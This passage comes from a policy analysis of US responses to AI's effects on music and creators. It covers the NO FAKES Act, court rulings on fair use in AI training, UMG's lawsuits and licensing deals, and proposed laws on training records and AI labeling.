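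The bill's text does not show whether Harleston's testimony influenced it, either. It includes most of what he requested, but other people wanted much of the same. The provision for record labels is the clearest benefit to his industry, but he did not request it at the hearing, so his testimony is an unlikely source for it. A reasonable guess is that the hearing helped the sponsors see how widely people supported a right they were already considering.

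### Support and opposition

The Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. More than 16,000 people had signed an open letter from SAG-AFTRA members supporting the bill (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Its supporters also include YouTube, TikTok and the RIAA, the record labels' trade association.

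The platforms' support is notable because they would have to carry out the takedowns, but it is weaker evidence about smaller companies. YouTube already uses fingerprinting in its Content ID system, which has matched uploads against copyrighted music for years. A small site would have to build or buy something similar.

Complete Music Update reported that three Republicans on the committee raised concerns about free speech even as the bill advanced. One of them, Ted Cruz of Texas, questioned whether the text protected parody well enough. EFF and the free-speech group FIRE oppose the bill. In Deeplinks' *Tell Congress* (2026), EFF argued that the bill would add another layer of censorship to existing takedown systems. EFF also described the right as covering a person's "general style", but that seems inconsistent with the text, which requires a replica to be readily identifiable as someone's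 actual voice or appearance. A new singer who merely works in Drake's style would not infringe.

The worry about takedowns is better founded. Suppose someone posts a realistic AI video of a senator in a satirical sketch. A court would probably find that the exception for satire applied, but the platform has to decide long before a court rules. It could owe $25,000 or more if it leaves the video up after a notice and later loses, while the bill imposes no penalty on it for taking the video down, even if the video was lawful.

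The bill limits a platform's liability to actual losses after an honest mistake, but only if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. The satirical video obviously is a replica, so this safeguard would not cover a platform that reasonably but wrongly thought the satire exception applied. Extending the safeguard to mistakes about the exceptions would remove some of the pressure to delete lawful material.

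Supporters can point to the penalties for false notices, which should discourage some careless complaints. The National Association of Broadcasters told congressional leaders in June that the bill preserved First Amendment protections, according to *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act* (Patience, 2026). That describes the exceptions fairly, but it is less convincing about the takedown procedure. A person with a good parody defence may still need to find a notary and wait two weeks for a video about that day's news to be restored.

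### The wider package and the Senate floor

During the summer, the White House offered to support the bill, along with the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, if Congress would block state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). This would be much broader preemption than the clause in S. 4591, which concerns only digital replicas. The White House had separately recommended that Congress consider a federal framework for replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news.

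The larger deal failed. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass S. 4591 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a formal vote if nobody objects. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on a Politico report, he asked whether the law might apply to satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. He told Blackburn that he was happy to work with her but objected "at least as of now".

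Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and committee work. The sponsors had indeed been revising the text for three years. But neither reply addressed what a platform would do when it received a notice about a parody.

Cruz's objection blocked only the attempt to skip the ordinary debate and vote, which Senate leaders could still schedule. That would take floor time and, if opponents resisted, normally sixty votes to end debate. The House would also have to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

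## What happened to consent for training, training records and labels?

Congress has not passed a law on consent for AI training, training records or the labeling of AI-generated content. California has laws on training records and labeling, but they are weaker than what Harleston wanted. American judges disagree about whether training requires consent. Meanwhile, UMG has sued some AI companies and licensed its music to others.

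### Consent in the courts

No American court had ruled on AI training when Harleston told the senators that doing it without a licence was plainly infringement. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the first decision came in February 2025, in a case that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, had brought against an AI developer called ROSS Intelligence, a start-up. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas had largely refused to decide the case without a trial, because the two sides disputed the facts. He then reconsidered and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Since he reached that answer only on his second attempt, it was probably not obvious.

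The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). According to the opinion, ROSS's contractors turned thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write above each court opinion, into questions. They matched each question with four to six passages from court opinions and graded how well each passage answered it. ROSS trained its search engine on about 25,000 of the resulting memos. Its customers saw only passages from public court opinions, not the headnotes.

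ROSS argued that this made its use transformative. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the judges disagreed because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Courts had allowed software companies to copy code when they needed to, but ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court said. The effect on the market also counted against ROSS, which had built a substitute for Westlaw.

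This is the best ruling so far for Harleston's position and a problem for Sag's theory of non-expressive use. ROSS lost even though none of Westlaw's writing reached its customers, a fact Sag would have counted strongly in ROSS's favour. Two music industry groups, the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association, backed Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026).

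But ROSS's system was not generative, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other AI cases to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, took the opposing view in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calling the decision a disservice to fair use.

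Two California judges ruled for developers of generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, so that amount reflects the cost of piracy rather than the cost of training.

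In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, mainly because they had presented a weak case. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since people could use a model to flood the market with competing works even if it never copied a sentence. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Both judges also refused to count lost training-licence fees as a harm, for much the same reason Sag had called the licensing argument circular.

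Chhabria's theory could apply well to music. In his written answers, Harleston said that people were uploading about 120,000 songs to streaming services every day, and that AI would increase that number and make human music harder to find. He raised this as an economic concern, but it may be a better legal argument than the one he relied on, provided the labels can prove the harm.

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that some AI training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. It was most doubtful about commercial developers who use vast numbers of works to make competing material, especially if they obtained the works illegally. Courts don't have to follow the office's advice.

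So far, one appeals court ruling supports Harleston, and it concerns a search engine. On generative AI, Chhabria's reasoning and Alsup's ruling on piracy support him, but both judges found the training itself to be fair use. All of these courts worked through the four fair use factors, and none treated the answer as self-evident.

### The July 2025 Senate hearing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held a hearing on AI training on 16 July 2025. He called the subject the largest intellectual property theft in American history. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), most of his opening statement was about how developers got their books. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, testified that the company had pirated well over 200 terabytes of books and articles and had sent more than 40 terabytes of pirated works to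 other users.

Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had reviewed more than forty academic papers on digital piracy for the US Patent and Trademark Office. He and his colleagues found that piracy reduced creators' income and that enforcement helped restore it. Smith expected pirated training data to do similar damage. His prediction is reasonable, but the papers were about people who pirated works instead of buying them, and people who use a chatbot are not necessarily doing so instead of buying a book.

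Five days later, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue a company that used their copyrighted work or personal data for AI without their express prior consent. This is the closest any bill has come to the opt-in rule that Harleston and Ortiz favoured. Because the claim would be separate from copyright infringement, fair use might not be a defence. Congress has not passed the bill, and neither sponsor is known to have linked it to the 2023 hearing.

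### UMG's lawsuits

In October 2023, three months after Harleston testified, UMG's publishing arm and the publishers Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued.

A year later the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs by training on them and by reproducing them in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling, arguing that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

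In court on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her interest in the outputs suggests she may not treat training as a single yes-or-no question.

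The publishers brought a second, $3 billion case over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims on 4 November but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The cases against music generators are closer to what Harleston had in mind. In June 2024 UMG, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which produce complete songs from written descriptions. Warner has since settled with Suno. UMG and Sony's first suit against Suno covers about 560 recordings, and in September 2026 they filed a second over 60,202 more. If they proved that Suno wilfully infringed all 60,202, the maximum statutory damages, at $150,000 per work, would be about $9 billion, compared with about $84 million in the first suit.

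Suno admits that it built its models from millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It argues that this was fair use and that the labels are misusing their copyrights. The labels say that even Suno's newer v6 models rely indirectly on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

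The Third Circuit's reasoning would probably hurt Suno more than Anthropic. Suno uses songs to make other songs, much as ROSS used a legal research tool to build another one. Claude has many uses unrelated to lyrics. But the Suno case is in Massachusetts and the Anthropic cases are in California, so neither court has to follow the Third Circuit.

On 31 July 2026 a Munich court found that Suno had infringed copyright and ordered it to disclose its revenue from the infringement, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had brought the case over six songs. The court spent thirty pages on American fair use because Suno had trained its model in the United States, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains. It held that Suno had no lawful access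 to the songs because it had got around YouTube's download restrictions. It also found that the model contained copies of the songs, since people could get them back out of it. The ruling doesn't bind American judges, though they may find its reasoning useful.

### The licensed market

Harleston predicted that AI companies would license music if the law was clear. He told the senators in his written answers that a legitimate market would take time and that "you have the power to determine the speed at which it materializes". He also said that pending lawsuits were holding the market back.

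A market for licensed AI training developed without action by Congress. In October 2024 UMG announced a partnership with Klay, a start-up that planned to train a music model only on licensed recordings. A year later UMG settled with Udio and licensed its recordings and songs for a new service, planned for 2026, in which users' creations would stay on the platform. The next day UMG announced that it would develop professional music tools with Stability AI, whose representative had defended unlicensed training at Harleston's 2023 hearing.

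Harleston was therefore right that AI companies would pay for music, and probably wrong about the lawsuits. UMG got its licensing deal with Udio by settling a lawsuit. A developer facing huge damages has a good reason to pay even if it thinks it would win, and the uncertainty Harleston complained about gave UMG some of its bargaining power.

Stability's position changed less than it seems. Brooks had defended fair use mainly for images and text, and in September 2023, two months after the hearing, Stability released a music generator trained on a licensed library. A company can think the law allows unlicensed training and still prefer a licence in an industry well equipped to sue. The deals are good evidence that licensing works for music, but not that it would work for the open web.

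It is also less clear what the licences do for artists. UMG's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff in October 2025 that the company would not license a model that used an artist's voice, or put their existing songs into new ones, without the artist's consent. That promise may not cover a model that learns from an artist's recordings without imitating them. The label often owns the recording, so the consent that copyright law requires must come from the label.

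In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued UMG and Warner over the proceeds of their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The lawsuit shows that paying a record company is different from paying musicians, though Harleston tended to treat the two as the same in his testimony. It does not prove that the companies owe anything.

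### Training records

The bill closest to Harleston's request for inspection is the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act. Senator Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced it in November 2024 and again in July 2025, eight days after he attended Hawley's hearing. Members of the House introduced a companion bill in January 2026. Congress has passed neither.

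The bill would let a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk without suing anyone. This is modeled on an existing procedure for identifying people who post infringing material online.

| Step | Harleston's request | TRAIN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Developers must record what they used, where it came from and what permission they had | No general duty to keep records |
| Asking to see them | Owners can inspect the records without suing | The owner swears to a good-faith belief that the developer used their work, and the clerk issues a subpoena |
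| What the owner sees | Detailed records of everything used in training | Copies of the owner's own works, or records that identify them |
| If the developer refuses | He did not say | A court presumes that the developer copied the work unless the developer proves otherwise |

This would give Harleston most of what he needed. An illustrator could find out whether a developer had used her pictures without paying for a lawsuit, and she would need only a good-faith belief to start. She could learn only about her own works, not the rest of the dataset, which addresses much of the trade secret objection that Harleston had dismissed.

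The lack of a duty to keep records is a weakness, although the presumption would partly make up for it. A developer with poor records would struggle to prove that it had not copied a work, so it would have a reason to keep better ones. But the presumption covers only copying. The developer could still argue fair use, and the copyright owner would still need to sue to get any money.

The labels' experience with Suno supports part of Harleston's complaint about secrecy. They could sue before they had Suno's training records because its output resembled famous songs, but Suno admitted how it got its audio only after they sued.

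Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed public disclosure instead. His Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, introduced in the House in April 2024, would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. It expired with that Congress. In February 2026 Schiff, by then a senator, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a similar bill, the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act. Congress has not passed that bill either.

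A copyright owner could search the notices under Schiff's bills without first suspecting a particular developer. But a useful notice is hard to write for a model trained on the web, where almost every page is under copyright and many do not name an owner. If the notice is too general, the owner will still need something like the TRAIN Act's subpoena.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from, whether any of it is under copyright and whether they bought or licensed it. A songwriter can learn from this summary that a company trained on copyrighted music, but not whether it used her song. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forced the company to give away trade secrets.

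In his written answers, Harleston praised the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The final Act requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models and machine-readable marks on AI-generated output.

Little connects the American measures to the 2023 hearing. Blackburn, who questioned Harleston that day, co-sponsors the TRAIN Act, but neither she nor Welch is known to have credited the hearing for it. No known statement links the hearing to Schiff's bills or AB 2013, and neither Schiff nor Curtis was in the Senate at the time.

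### Labels

Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, had already proposed labels before Harleston asked for them. His AI Disclosure Act, introduced in June 2023, would have required a disclaimer on AI-generated output. Fifteen days after Harleston testified, Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Labeling Act. It would have required a clear notice on AI-generated images, video and audio, and required chatbots to tell users that they were talking to a machine. The bill expired in January 2025. Neither sponsor is known to have mentioned the hearing, and bills usually take longer than two weeks to write, so the timing is only weak evidence that the hearing prompted the bill.

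Blackburn introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media (COPIED) Act in July 2024 with two Democrats, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and they reintroduced it in April 2025. The bill would require companies that offer AI tools to let users attach information about where content came from, and it would generally prohibit removing that information. It has not passed. Blackburn's sponsorship is again the only visible link to the 2023 hearing.

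The COPIED Act would also require a developer to get the owner's express permission to train on a work that carried this information. This rule resembles the "Do Not Train" tag that Rao proposed in 2023, but its default is closer to Harleston's, because an owner who attached the information would not also have to add an objection. Like Rao's tag, it would not protect files already in circulation.

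California has gone furthest on labels. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio the systems create. Providers must also offer a free tool for detecting the mark and give users the option of a visible label. Legislators passed the act in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. No known statement by its sponsors links it to Harleston's hearing.

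The hidden mark is of limited use to a listener, because the user who makes the track decides whether to add a label that people can notice. From January 2027, an amendment will require large social networks, search engines and file-sharing sites to show users any such data they find in a file. The amendment does not name music streaming services.

The music industry has meanwhile been developing its own AI labels. Harleston said in his written answers that the music data consortium DDEX was already adding information about AI to its format. In September 2025 Spotify said it would display credits based on the DDEX standard, which can show separately whether a track used AI for the vocals, the instruments or the production. These credits describe tracks made partly with AI much better than a single "AI-generated" label would. But Spotify relies on record labels and distributors to supply the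 information, and someone uploading an unauthorised clone of Drake's voice has a strong incentive to leave it out.
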